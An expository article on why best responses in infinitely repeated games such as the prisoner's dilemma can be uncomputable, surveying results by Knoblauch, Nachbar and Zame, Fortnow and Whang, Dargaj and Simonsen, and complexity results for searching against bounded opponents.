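# The uncomputability of the best response over all policies, and what it means for equilibrium concepts in AI

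## Policies, best responses and what it means to compute them

In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns a player at least as much as any other policy would against the same opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Economists and AI researchers base much of what they claim about how rational players interact on this concept. The definitions leave open how a player finds its policy, which matters when the player is a computer program. In an unending interaction, some quite ordinary programs have no best response that a program can play, and no program can find best responses in general. This raises the question of what should replace Nash equilibrium for players that can search only part of the space of policies.

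### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the literature works with one example. Two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use these payoffs, with the player's own listed first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

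In a single round, defecting gives a player a payoff one higher than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Repetition changes this because a player can make later moves depend on earlier ones.

The history is the record of all moves so far. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^T histories of length T. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history, including histories that would never occur under that policy. One well-known policy, grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

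Now suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. The player then faces a one-player decision problem with two states. Up to and including the player's first defection, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 4. From then on, cooperating always yields 0 and defecting always yields 1. The same reduction works for any number of opponents with any policies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) merge the game and the other players' policies into a single process, called the player's subjective environment, which takes in that player's actions and returns observations and rewards. This environment does not depend on the player's own policy. If the game and the opponents are all computable, so is the environment, because one program can simulate them all.

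A best response is then a policy with the highest expected payoff in this environment. The comparison includes all policies, even those that no computer could carry out, and such a policy is sometimes called a "global" best response to stress this. An ε-best response comes within ε of the best attainable payoff. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, a study of an idealised learning agent, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a stricter version that requires the policy to be within ε of the best after every history, not only at the start. If every player's policy is an ε-best response to the others' policies, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

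### Two ways to value an endless game

To compare policies over infinitely many rounds, one has to turn an endless stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃, … into a single number. The discounted payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and the factor in front keeps the total on the scale of a single round. Against grim trigger, cooperating for ever earns 3. Defecting from the start earns 4 once and 1 ever after, which comes to 4 − 3δ. So cooperation is a best response when δ is at least 1/3, and two grim triggers then form a Nash equilibrium in which nobody ever defects.

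The limit-of-means payoff is the long-run average payoff per round, defined as the lower limit of the running averages because these may not converge. No finite stretch of play affects it. A player who earns 0 for a million rounds and 3 in every round after that has a limit-of-means payoff of 3.

This choice decides whether best responses exist. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that they exist under discounting if there are finitely many actions and observations and the rewards are bounded. First, two policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same payoff. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above, the difference after a hundred rounds of agreement is at most about 0.0001. Second, suppose the payoffs of a sequence of deterministic policies approach the least upper bound on the payoff. There are only finitely many ways to play the first round, so infinitely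 many policies in the sequence share one of them. Among those, infinitely many also share a way of playing the second round, and the same holds for each later round. Combining these shared choices gives a single policy that agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence over any given number of initial rounds, so its payoff must equal the least upper bound. In mathematical terms, the space of policies is compact and the payoff is continuous on it.

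Without these conditions, a best response might not exist. For example, if a player could name any positive whole number k and receive 1 − 1/k, every choice would have a better one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the discounted sum might diverge if rewards are unbounded.

Under limit of means, the first half of the argument fails because agreement over any finite number of rounds guarantees nothing about the payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, construct a simple opponent that exploits this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent defects until the player first defects, in round t. After that, it defects in every round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in all the others. The player then does best by continuing to defect, which earns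 1 in one round out of every t + 1 and 4 in the rest, an average of 4 − 3/(t + 1). First defecting in round 1 gives an average of 2.5, in round 9 gives 3.7, and in round 99 gives 3.97. Delaying the first defection by one round always raises the average, but a player who never defects earns 0. Hence there is no best response, computable or otherwise. There is an ε-best response for every ε > 0; for example, first defecting in round 299 gets within 0.01 of 4.

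With a discount factor of 0.9, the same opponent doesn't cause this problem, because delayed rewards are now worth less. The best response is to cooperate once and then always defect, which gives a payoff of about 2.43.

### Counting policies

A deterministic policy for n rounds that reacts to the opponent's past moves must specify one action for the first round, two for the second (one for each move the opponent may have made), four for the third, and so on, for a total of 2^n − 1 actions. Each action is "cooperate" or "defect", so there are 2^(2^n − 1) such policies: 128 for three rounds, 2,147,483,648 for five and about 9 × 10^307 for ten. Letting the policy also react to the player's own past moves would add no new behaviour in play, because the policy and the opponent's moves already determine them.

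If the game has no last round, there are uncountably many policies. Even a policy that ignores the opponent is an endless sequence of two symbols, and no list can contain all such sequences. Programs are only countably many, because they are finite texts that one can list by length and then alphabetically. Almost every policy therefore has no program that plays it.

Programs and computable opponents are both countable, so there are enough programs to give each such opponent a best response. Counting therefore leaves open whether these best responses are computable. Against grim trigger, a patient player does have a computable best response, which is to always cooperate.

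Dargaj and Simonsen give a whole class of cases where the count misleads. They call a game trivial for a player if the most it can earn in a round is the same whatever the opponent does. Matching pennies is trivial in this sense: both players show heads or tails, one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, and either can win against any given move. Repeated for ever, it has just as many policies as the prisoner's dilemma. Yet every computable deterministic opponent has a computable best response under limit of means, which is to run the opponent's program on the history so far, see what it will do next and play the winning reply. (Determinism matters here. Fortnow and Whang describe a coin-flipping opponent in matching pennies against which a player can average 1 − 2^(−k) for every k but never 1, so no best response exists.)

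In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the opponent can hold the player to 1 or let it earn 4, and can base this choice on the player's earlier actions. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that in two-player games under limit of means, there is a computable opponent to which a best response exists but no best response is computable exactly when the opponent has this power to reward and punish, that is, when the game is not trivial for the player. The proof has to exhibit such an opponent, and counting policies does not help to find one.

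### Degrees of computability

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of instructions and unlimited memory. A policy is computable if some Turing machine, given any finite history, halts and outputs the policy's action. A Turing machine can do anything an ordinary computer can, so if no Turing machine can do a task, no ordinary computer can do it either, however fast it is.

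The best-known task of this kind is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program P that runs H on P's own text and does the opposite, looping for ever if H answers "halts" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". H would be wrong about P, so no such H exists. One can still confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program will never stop.

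The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how far they are from having a program that answers them. In the formal definition, a question's level depends on how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" one needs to state it in terms of things a program can check. The first levels, with an example of each, are:

| Level | How a yes or no comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁, decidable | A program always halts with the right answer | Does program p halt within 1,000 steps? |
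| Σ₁ | A search confirms every yes | Does p ever halt? |
| Π₁ | A search confirms every no | Does p run for ever? |
| Δ₂, limit computable | A program's guesses change finitely often and end up right | Does p halt while q runs for ever? |
| Σ₂ | Something exists that passes infinitely many checks | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | For every case, a search succeeds | Does p halt on every input? |

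The last row matters for games because a program that fails to halt on some history does not define a policy. Checking whether an arbitrary program defines a policy is therefore already a Π₂ question.

Payoffs and probabilities are real numbers, and a real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested precision. (Wyeth and colleagues prefer the term "estimable".) For example, the discounted payoff of a match between two given computable, deterministic policies is computable if the discount factor is computable. A program can simulate the match until the remaining rounds can change the payoff by less than the permitted error.

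A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, even if the program can't determine how far it still has to go. The usual example is Solomonoff's prior, the probability that a universal Turing machine fed with coin flips will output a text beginning with a given string. A program can try more and more inputs, run each for longer, and add up the probabilities of those that produce the string. The total rises toward the correct value, but further inputs or longer runs may always add to it.

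The guesses for a limit computable quantity may rise or fall, and are guaranteed only to converge to it. Solomonoff's prior again gives an example. The probability of the next symbol given the string so far is a ratio of two quantities whose guesses only rise, but the guesses for the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter compare a program that produces such guesses to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approximate. They propose it as the minimum for any theoretical ideal of a perfect agent, arguing that an ideal that cannot be approximated is useless as a guide to research.

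Leike and Hutter show that if the environment is known and computable, and the discount function is computable, then an ε-best response is computable. For an exact best response, they establish only limit computability. The difficulty is that a program can calculate the value of each action to a thousand decimal places, but if two values still look equal, the calculation doesn't show whether they are exactly equal or differ at a later digit. Either action is good enough for an ε-best response. An exact best response requires the better action if there is one, so the program can only keep a default choice and switch if further calculation reveals a difference.

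### Existence, a program and a procedure

"The best response is uncomputable" can thus mean that no best response exists, that one exists but no program plays it, or that no single procedure can find one from a description of the opponents. Against the opponent that rewards waiting, no best response exists.

Under discounting, a best response always exists, but a player with limited computing power may be unable to play it or to work out what it is. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, start from the finite automata that economists use to model limited rationality. These are machines with a fixed number of internal states (grim trigger needs two). For every automaton opponent, some automaton plays a best response, but working out which one can require a Turing machine. Players modelled as automata may therefore be unable to choose the best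 responses they are able to play. Nachbar and Zame show that letting the players be Turing machines makes things worse, because in a large class of discounted games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some policies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

Proving that a program for the best policy exists is different from finding it, and the gap is widest in short games. Leike and Hutter consider agents that care only about the first m rounds. Only finitely many policies differ over those rounds, so the best of them is a finite table, and some program contains that table, however intractable the environment is. They therefore treat the finite-lifetime problem as a function from m to a policy, and ask how hard that function is to compute. In five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the table has 31 entries, so there are about two billion possible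 tables. Some program plays the best one, but knowing that it exists does not help identify it.

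## A computable opponent to which no computable policy is a best response

If a game has no last round, no finite table can hold a whole policy, and there may be no program that computes a best response, even when the opponent is an ordinary program. In a toy example, the player names 0 or 1 in each round. It earns 1 per round, whichever number it names, until the opponent starts to punish it. After that, it earns 0 in every round.

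The opponent uses a numbered list of all Turing machines. In round n, the player must not name the number that machine n outputs on input n. The opponent cannot always tell at once whether the player has broken this rule, because machine n may run for a very long time before it halts, or may never halt. The opponent therefore rechecks all earlier rounds before each round T, by running machines 1 to T − 1 for T steps each, with each machine's own number as its input. If a machine has halted with the number that the player named in the corresponding round, the opponent punishes the player for ever. Each round's check is finite, so the opponent is computable.

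One best response names 1 if machine n halts on input n with output 0, names 0 if it halts with output 1, and names either number otherwise. The opponent never punishes this policy, so it earns 1 in every round, the most the game offers.

No program plays such a policy. Until the opponent punishes it, a deterministic program for the player receives the same observation in every round, so the numbers it names form a fixed sequence. A second program can compute this sequence: given n, it simulates the player through n unpunished rounds and outputs the nth number. This second program is machine m on the list of machines, for some m. If the player reaches round m unpunished, it names exactly what machine m outputs on input m. Machine m halts on that input, so the opponent eventually detects the match.

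More computing power does not help the player, because a program that runs for a century before each move is still on the list. The player must commit to a move in round n, whereas the opponent can take any amount of time to check. If the player could revise its moves, a program could play the best response by naming 1 at first and switching to 0 if machine n ever halted with output 1. The best response is therefore limit computable, but this program cannot play it in the actual game, where only the first guess counts.

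The player only has to answer correctly for machines that halt with output 0 or 1. Both numbers are safe when machine n runs for ever, so the player does not need to solve the halting problem. Two sets are recursively inseparable if no program that always halts can answer "yes" on all of one set and "no" on all of the other, whatever it answers elsewhere. The machines that halt on their own number with output 0 and those that halt with some other output form such a pair. Dargaj and Simonsen use inseparable sets to build their opponents, as do Nachbar and Zame.

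### Randomising does not help

A computable policy that flips coins cannot be a best response either. To earn 1, it would have to escape punishment with certainty, so every number it might name would have to be safe. A deterministic program could then do as well by always choosing a number to which the policy gives positive probability. (If the program can only approximate the two probabilities, it refines both until it can confirm that one of them is above zero.) This program would be a computable, deterministic best response, which cannot exist. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves the general principle for discounted games: if a randomising policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives positive probability.

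The opponent punishes every computable policy with probability 1, even if the policy randomises. Suppose a randomising program had a positive chance of escaping punishment for ever. By Lévy's zero-one law, a standard result in probability theory, this chance would be above 3/4 after some opening sequence of numbers. A new program could play this opening from a table. In each later round n, it would calculate the original's probabilities of naming 0 and 1 in round n, given the opening, and choose a number whose probability is above 1/4. At least one number qualifies, and an unsafe number cannot, because the original would then fail with probability above 1/4. The new program would therefore be deterministic and always safe, which is impossible.

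### The price of a late punishment

Under limit of means, a punishment that starts in round one billion lowers the payoff as much as one that starts in round two, because the long-run average is 0 either way. Every computable policy in the toy game therefore has an expected payoff of 0, while the best response has 1. For any ε below 1, no ε-best response is computable.

With discounting, however, a program can do nearly as well as the best response. If δ = 0.9, a program that stores safe numbers for the first 44 rounds and then names any numbers earns at least 0.99. In general, as Nachbar notes, a program facing a computable opponent can ignore all rounds after some distant one and still come within ε of the best payoff. The exact best response remains uncomputable, because even a very late punishment lowers the payoff. The uncomputability theorem for discounted games therefore matters much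 less in practice than the one for limit of means, because the payoff lost by using a program may be almost nothing.

### From the toy game to the prisoner's dilemma

The toy game is convenient because naming 0 and naming 1 have the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player's two actions have different payoffs, and the opponent can reward or punish only by cooperating or defecting.

The same construction works under limit of means, with "cooperate" and "defect" replacing the two numbers. The opponent cooperates until it discovers that the player did in some round n what machine n outputs on input n, and defects from then on. A player that never matches machine n's output in round n earns at least 3 in every round, whereas one that matches it even once averages at most 1. The best response is to do the opposite of machine n's output in round n if that output is "cooperate" or "defect",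 and to defect in all other rounds. Every deterministic computable policy averages at least 2 less than the best response.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that such opponents exist in this game. She constructed two computable policies under limit of means. The first has no best response, and the second has a best response but no computable one.

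Fortnow and Whang strengthened her result with an opponent that needs little computing power and does not punish the player forever. The opponent plays in phases, with phase m lasting 2^m rounds. Each phase number encodes three numbers i, j and k, which the opponent uses to check one program in one earlier round. It defects for the whole phase if program i, given the history up to round 2^⟨i,j⟩ (where ⟨i,j⟩ is a single number that encodes i and j), would have chosen the player's actual next move after exactly k steps of computation. Otherwise, it cooperates. Because it simulates only k steps, it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds played.

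A player that follows program i fails such a check for every j, and so fails infinitely often. Each phase is about as long as all earlier rounds together. Even if the player earned 4 in every earlier round, a phase in which it earns at most 1 would pull its average down to about 2.5. So no computable policy has a limit-of-means payoff above 2.5. The best response earns 4, because the opponent checks only rounds just after powers of two, which are so rare that the payoff lost by cooperating in some of them vanishes in the average.

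No computable policy is a best response to Fortnow and Whang's opponent, even if early mistakes are forgiven. In the toy game, a player can never recover from one early mistake, so it may seem fairer to compare a policy only with others that begin in the same way. Fortnow and Whang allow for this with a "grace period" of any finite length. Against their opponent, a player can recover from any finite number of mistakes and still earn 4, but every computable policy keeps making new ones.

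The simple transfer to the prisoner's dilemma fails under discounting. Suppose the rule requires the player to cooperate in round n, but the opponent will not notice a violation for another hundred rounds. Defecting gains the player 1 immediately. With δ = 0.9, the later punishment reduces the present value of the player's payoffs by less than 0.001, so the player should defect. A program can check whether the punishment is near enough to matter and ignore the rest of the rule.

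To prevent this, an opponent can compensate the player so that the player loses nothing by obeying. Suppose that δ = 1/3 and that the rule applies only in every other round. If the player defects in one of these test rounds, the opponent defects in the next round; if the player cooperates in the test, the opponent cooperates in the next round. Either way, the player does best to defect in that next round. Defecting in the test then brings 4 + 1/3 × 1, and cooperating brings 3 + 1/3 × 4. Both equal 13/3. For larger δ, the opponent can keep the two equal by defecting in the next round with probability 1/(3δ) after a defection in the test. The player is now indifferent between its two actions in every test, as in the toy game, so a permanent punishment makes the forbidden action strictly worse, however far in the future it begins.

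According to Dargaj and Simonsen, the discounted games covered by Nachbar and Zame's theorem have the paradox of the prisoner's dilemma, in which rational players earn less than they would if both were forced to act irrationally. Nachbar and Zame's construction prescribes cooperation and defection along the expected course of play, with the inseparable sets built in. Unlike Knoblauch, they also make the policy with no computable best response part of an equilibrium. They give sufficient conditions for a game to have such a policy and conjecture that these conditions are not necessary.

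### Which games have such an opponent

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to when the player knows the opponent's action and replies as well as possible. Each of the opponent's actions allows the player some highest payoff, and the minmax payoff is the smallest of these. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player can earn at most 4 against cooperation and 1 against defection, so the minmax payoff is 1. A game is trivial if the player can never earn more than the minmax payoff.

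Therefore, under limit of means, if a player can earn strictly more than its minmax payoff in some round, some computable opponent has a best response but no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen show that some opponent, like the one that rewards waiting, has no best response at all if and only if the same condition holds.

The construction alternates test rounds with reward rounds so that a best response exists but is uncomputable. The opponent plays an action that allows the player its highest payoff, and switches permanently to one that allows a lower payoff if the player fails a test. Reward rounds are needed because in some games the action required to pass a test greatly reduces the player's payoff, and the player might otherwise prefer the punishment. The toy game doesn't need reward rounds, and neither does the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, since a player that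 cooperates in a test still earns 3.

The proof in the 2020 paper has a gap that affects the prisoner's dilemma itself. Each test requires either the action that can earn the player its highest payoff or the player's best reply to the punishing action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are "defect", so a player that always defects passes every test and earns 4. To fix the proof, the tests can replace the second action with one that differs from the first, and add enough reward rounds to make up for the payoff the player loses by taking it. This works whenever the player has at least two actions. The theorem omits this condition but needs it, because a player with only one action has only one policy, which is trivially a computable best response.

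### Opponents that are themselves rational

The opponents so far may harm themselves to harm the player. The opponent used to extend the toy game to the prisoner's dilemma cooperates while the best response mostly defects, though this opponent would earn more by always defecting. Assuming that opponents are rational might therefore remove the problem, unless a policy with no computable best response can belong to a Nash equilibrium, in which it is itself a best response.

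Dargaj and Simonsen prove that under limit of means it can, exactly when the player has at least two actions and the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the player earns strictly more than its minmax payoff. The same condition applies to subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that arise only if someone deviates.

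The construction starts from the folk theorem for repeated games. If some weighted average of the payoffs in the table, with rational weights, gives every player at least its minmax payoff, then some Nash equilibrium in computable policies yields these average payoffs. The players follow a fixed schedule of actions, and if one deviates, the other holds it to its minmax payoff forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, the schedule could be to cooperate in every round, which yields 3 for each player.

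Dargaj and Simonsen then turn rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on into tests. Only 19 of the first million rounds are tests, so they do not affect the long-run average. Outside the tests, both players carry on as if the tests had gone as scheduled. The player can keep its payoff only by passing every test, which no program can do.

For subgame-perfect equilibrium, Dargaj and Simonsen replace the permanent punishment with a finite one, so that the players return to the schedule after any history. If the opponent discovers a violation in round T, it punishes until round T², so a discovery in round 1,000 leads to punishment until round 1,000,000. Finitely many violations do not lower the player's long-run payoff, but infinitely many reduce it to the minmax payoff. A best response can therefore fail only finitely many tests. If a program could play a best response, adding a table of correct answers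 for the failed tests would give a program that separates the inseparable sets.

Some well-known games illustrate the two conditions. A "yes" in the third column means that some computable opponent has a best response but no computable best response. A "yes" in the fourth column means that such an opponent can also be part of an equilibrium.

| Game | Minmax payoff | Can the player ever earn more? | Can it earn more in a Nash equilibrium? |
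|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | No | No |
| Deadlock | 2 | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | Yes | Yes, for example 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1 | Yes | Yes, for example 3 |

Rock-paper-scissors is trivial for the same reason as matching pennies. In Deadlock, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A player can earn more than 2 only if the other earns less than its minmax payoff, which no equilibrium allows. In stag hunt, two players earn a reward by hunting a stag together, and doing so in every round is an equilibrium.

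A computer can easily decide which case a game falls into. Checking the condition without equilibrium takes one pass through the payoff table. To check the equilibrium condition, the computer plots each cell of the table as a point, draws the smallest convex shape containing all the points, and cuts away everything below either player's minmax payoff. The condition holds if the remaining region contains a point where the player earns more than its minmax payoff. For a table with n rows and m columns, this check takes time of order nm log(nm). The journal version, Dargaj and Simonsen (2023), *A complete characterization of infinitely repeated two-player games*, includes both characterisations and the decidability result.

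The 2020 paper did not settle the question for discounted games or for games in which players may randomise. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response under Subgame-Perfect Equilibria* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a game to have such an equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold. These conditions again compare the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium with the minmax payoffs, and a program can check them in polynomial time.

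The equilibrium results are also limited, because two programs cannot play an equilibrium in which one policy has no computable best response. The other policy is a best response to it, so it must be uncomputable. The first policy is rational only against such an uncomputable partner. Dargaj and Simonsen also build their equilibria by modifying computable ones with the same payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two programs could play grim trigger and earn 3 each. The results show that an opponent's rationality, as Nash equilibrium defines it, does not guarantee that a program can respond to it optimally, but they do not show that programs lack good equilibria to play.

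### Are such opponents contrived?

The characterisations show that opponents with no computable best response exist in games that are not special. This partly answers the objection that nobody would meet an opponent that simulates every Turing machine and waits indefinitely for a reason to punish. Trivial games such as matching pennies require an exact tie between the player's highest payoffs against the opponent's different actions. If the opponent has at least two actions and the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of such a tie is zero. The equilibrium condition is more selective, since it is false in Deadlock and stays false under small changes to the payoffs.

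Each theorem proves that at least one such opponent exists, but not that such opponents are common within a game or how often a player would meet one. The constructions also rely on the unusual condition that no program can calculate in advance how long the opponent might take to discover a violation. If the toy opponent had a computable deadline for punishing each violation, the player could run the same check before naming a number and always be safe.

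An opponent with a fixed number of internal states cannot keep track of an ever-growing set of unfinished checks. Fortnow and Whang show that a single program can eventually play a best response to every finite automaton, though the number of rounds it needs may be exponential in the number of states. They also show that an opponent whose memory can grow may have no computable best response, even if it uses only a modest amount of computing time per round.

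The strength of the objection therefore depends on the claim being made. A single contrived opponent refutes the claim that a sufficiently powerful program can play a best response to any other program. To apply the theorems to a claim about a restricted class of opponents, someone must first show that the class contains an opponent to which no computable policy is a best response.

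## Finding a best response from the opponent's program

Even if every opponent in a class has a best response that a very simple program can play, there may be no method for finding that program. An example is a class with one opponent for each Turing machine M. The player moves left or right in round 1, and its later moves make no difference. The opponent runs M on an empty input, one step per round. If M halts with output 0, the opponent punishes a player that moved left. If M halts with output 1, it punishes a player that moved right. Otherwise it never punishes. As in the toy game, the player earns 1 per round until the punishment starts and 0 afterwards.

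For every M, "always left" or "always right" is a best response. Suppose a program F could read the text of any of these opponents and return a best response to it. One could then write a machine M that constructs the text of its own opponent, runs F on that text and looks at the first move of the policy that F returns. M halts with output 0 if that move is left and with output 1 if it is right. The opponent then punishes F's choice, although the other move was safe, so no such F exists. (M needs access to its own text, which a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem provides.)

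A coin toss picks a safe first move with probability at least 1/2 against each of these opponents, and no procedure can guarantee a noticeably higher probability. If F randomises, M can estimate how likely F is to choose each move and make the more likely one unsafe.

A player who happens to know what M does can play perfectly, unlike in the toy game. For a player who has to guess, a late punishment again matters under limit of means but hardly at all under discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player can run M for 51 steps before moving. If M has not halted by then, either move is good enough, because a punishment that starts after round 51 lowers the player's payoff by less than 0.005.

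### Searching up to a horizon

If the game has a fixed number of rounds and the opponent's program always answers, exhaustive search finds a best response. Against a deterministic opponent, the player's actions determine the opponent's replies, so the search only has to compare sequences of actions. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma allow 1,024 such sequences, compared with about 9 × 10^307 policies. A program can simulate the match for each sequence and keep the one with the highest payoff. If the opponent randomises, the program works backwards from the last round, computing the expected payoff of each action after every history, given that the player continues optimally. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, credit Megiddo and Wigderson with observing that this problem is trivial for a Turing machine.

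The search has to compare payoffs exactly, which is easy if they are fractions. If a program can only approximate them, there may be no general procedure for finding a best response, even in a single round. Suppose moving left gives a payoff of 1/2, and moving right gives 1/2 + 2^(−t) if M halts after t steps with output 0, 1/2 − 2^(−t) if it halts after t steps with output 1, and 1/2 otherwise. Running M for long enough gives both payoffs to any precision, but no procedure picks a best action for every M, for the same reason as before. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, proves that best responses in finite games need not be computable when payoffs are computable real numbers, but that approximate equilibria and responses that allow for error are computable.

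Leike and Hutter cut an endless discounted game off at an effective horizon, so that there is a last round to work back from. Rewards beyond this horizon carry less than ε/2 of the total weight. With a constant discount factor δ, the rounds after round m carry a fraction δ^m of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the program finds the smallest m for which δ^m < ε/2 and searches the first m rounds. The other half of ε allows for errors in the calculation.

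For ε = 0.01, the tail must weigh less than 0.005. This requires 51 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and 528 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99. With two actions per round, there are about 2 × 10^15 action sequences for the shorter horizon and 9 × 10^158 for the longer one. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need 26 days for the first and about 3 × 10^142 years for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing ε to 0.001 adds 22 rounds, which multiplies the number of sequences by about four million. An ε-best response can therefore take far too long to find in practice, even though it is computable.

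This search finds a plan whose value, measured from the start of the game, is within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter ask for a policy that is within ε of the best after every history. Their proof selects, after each history, an action whose value is within ε of the best, assuming optimal play from then on. But the policy may lose a little more in each later round, and these losses can add up. Suppose a player receives nothing until it claims a prize, which then gives a reward of 1 in every round. With δ = 0.99, each round of delay lowers the player's value by 0.01. A player that tolerates a loss of 0.02 at each decision could therefore delay forever and receive nothing. If the player instead tolerates ε/2 in the first round, ε/4 in the second, ε/8 in the third and so on, the total loss stays below ε, so the theorem still holds.

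### Opponents that may never answer

Exhaustive search never finishes if the opponent's program runs forever without returning an action. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the weight of later rounds, but the program may run forever within a single round.

Suppose the player chooses between a safe and a risky action. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every round from then on. After the risky action, the opponent runs a program M and responds only once M halts, after which the player receives a reward of 1 in every round. If M never halts, the game stops and the player receives nothing more. The risky action is best exactly when M halts, and the wrong choice always gives 1/2 less reward than the right one. A procedure that found a 0.4-best response for every M would therefore solve the halting problem.

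Leike and Hutter use a choice of this kind to prove that ε-best play can be uncomputable even for an agent with a finite lifetime, if the lifetime is part of the input. In their construction, the agent's first observations encode a number n, and the risky action pays only if a certain search involving n succeeds. One environment can therefore cover every n. No program can correctly determine for every n whether the search succeeds, so no program is within ε of the best after every history.

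No general method can decide whether a program answers on every history, so we can't rely on checking programs in advance to exclude such opponents. Chen and colleagues instead limit the number of steps the opponent's program can take to choose a move. The limit depends on the length of the history, and if the program has not chosen by then, its move counts as defection. Every program then defines a policy, and a search over finitely many rounds always ends.

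### Opponents with limited time and memory

Once there is a clock, we can ask how long the search must take. Chen and colleagues study opponents whose computing time is polynomial in the number of rounds. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether the player can earn at least k in n rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against such an opponent. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most computer scientists think none exists.

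In the proof, the opponent treats the player's opening moves as true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula. The opponent cooperates for the rest of the game if these values make the formula true, and defects otherwise. The opponent can quickly check a proposed solution, but the player has to find one, and with 100 variables there are about 10^30 candidates.

A more powerful opponent makes the player's problem harder. Chen and colleagues prove this for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by their difficulty for time-limited programs, much as the arithmetical hierarchy does for programs without a time limit. The best-response problem is complete for the level above the one the opponent can use. If these levels are distinct, as most researchers believe, finding a best response is harder than playing the opponent's policy.

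When the opponent remembers only N bits and updates them after each round, finding a best response is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The player's moves can steer the opponent's memory through the steps of a long computation, so the player may have to work out whether any sequence of moves leads that computation to a favourable result. This search may take exponential time.

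### Opponents that are finite automata

The search is much easier if the opponent is a small automaton and the player knows its design. The player can represent a deterministic automaton with s states as a graph with s nodes. Each node has one arrow per action, labelled with the player's payoff and leading to the opponent's next state. The player faces the same problem after any two histories that lead to the same state, so a best response needs only one action for each state. An automaton with s states can therefore play a best response.

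Under discounting, the best payoff v(s) attainable from state s satisfies

v(s) = max over actions a of [(1 − δ)u(s, a) + δv(s′)],

where u(s, a) is the immediate payoff and s′ is the opponent's next state. There is one such equation per state, and standard methods solve them in polynomial time. Under limit of means, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, point out that the player only needs to consider simple cycles, which visit each state at most once.

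Tit-for-tat, for instance, cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. It has two states and allows three simple cycles. Always cooperating earns 3 per round, always defecting earns 1, and alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2, so always cooperating is a best response. This is still true with δ = 0.9, where the discounted averages from the first round are 3, 1.3 and about 2.1. With the map, there is no need to check 2 × 10^15 action sequences.

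The map can still become very large. A program that remembers 50 bits may have about 10^15 states, so a method that is fast relative to the number of states can be slow relative to the length of the program. The map also grows quickly with the number of opponents, because the player must consider every combination of their states. Thirty opponents with two states each have over a billion combinations. Gilboa's *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (1988) shows that finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed but is "difficult" otherwise.

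Uncertainty about which automaton the opponent uses has a similar effect. The player must track which candidates the history has ruled out and which state each remaining candidate would be in. Ten candidates with five states each give up to 6^10 combinations (about 60 million). *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) proves that the problem is not polynomial in general. Even checking whether a given automaton is a best response is hard. Both problems become polynomial if the number of candidates is known in advance, for example because the opponent can only use automata of a certain size.

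According to Mor and colleagues, Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, showed that the tighter the limit on the number of states in a player's automaton, the harder it is to design the best one, even though there are fewer automata to consider. A player with enough states can copy the opponent's map and choose the best action at each point. With fewer states, it has to treat some different situations alike, and whether it should merge two of them depends on how it handles all the others.

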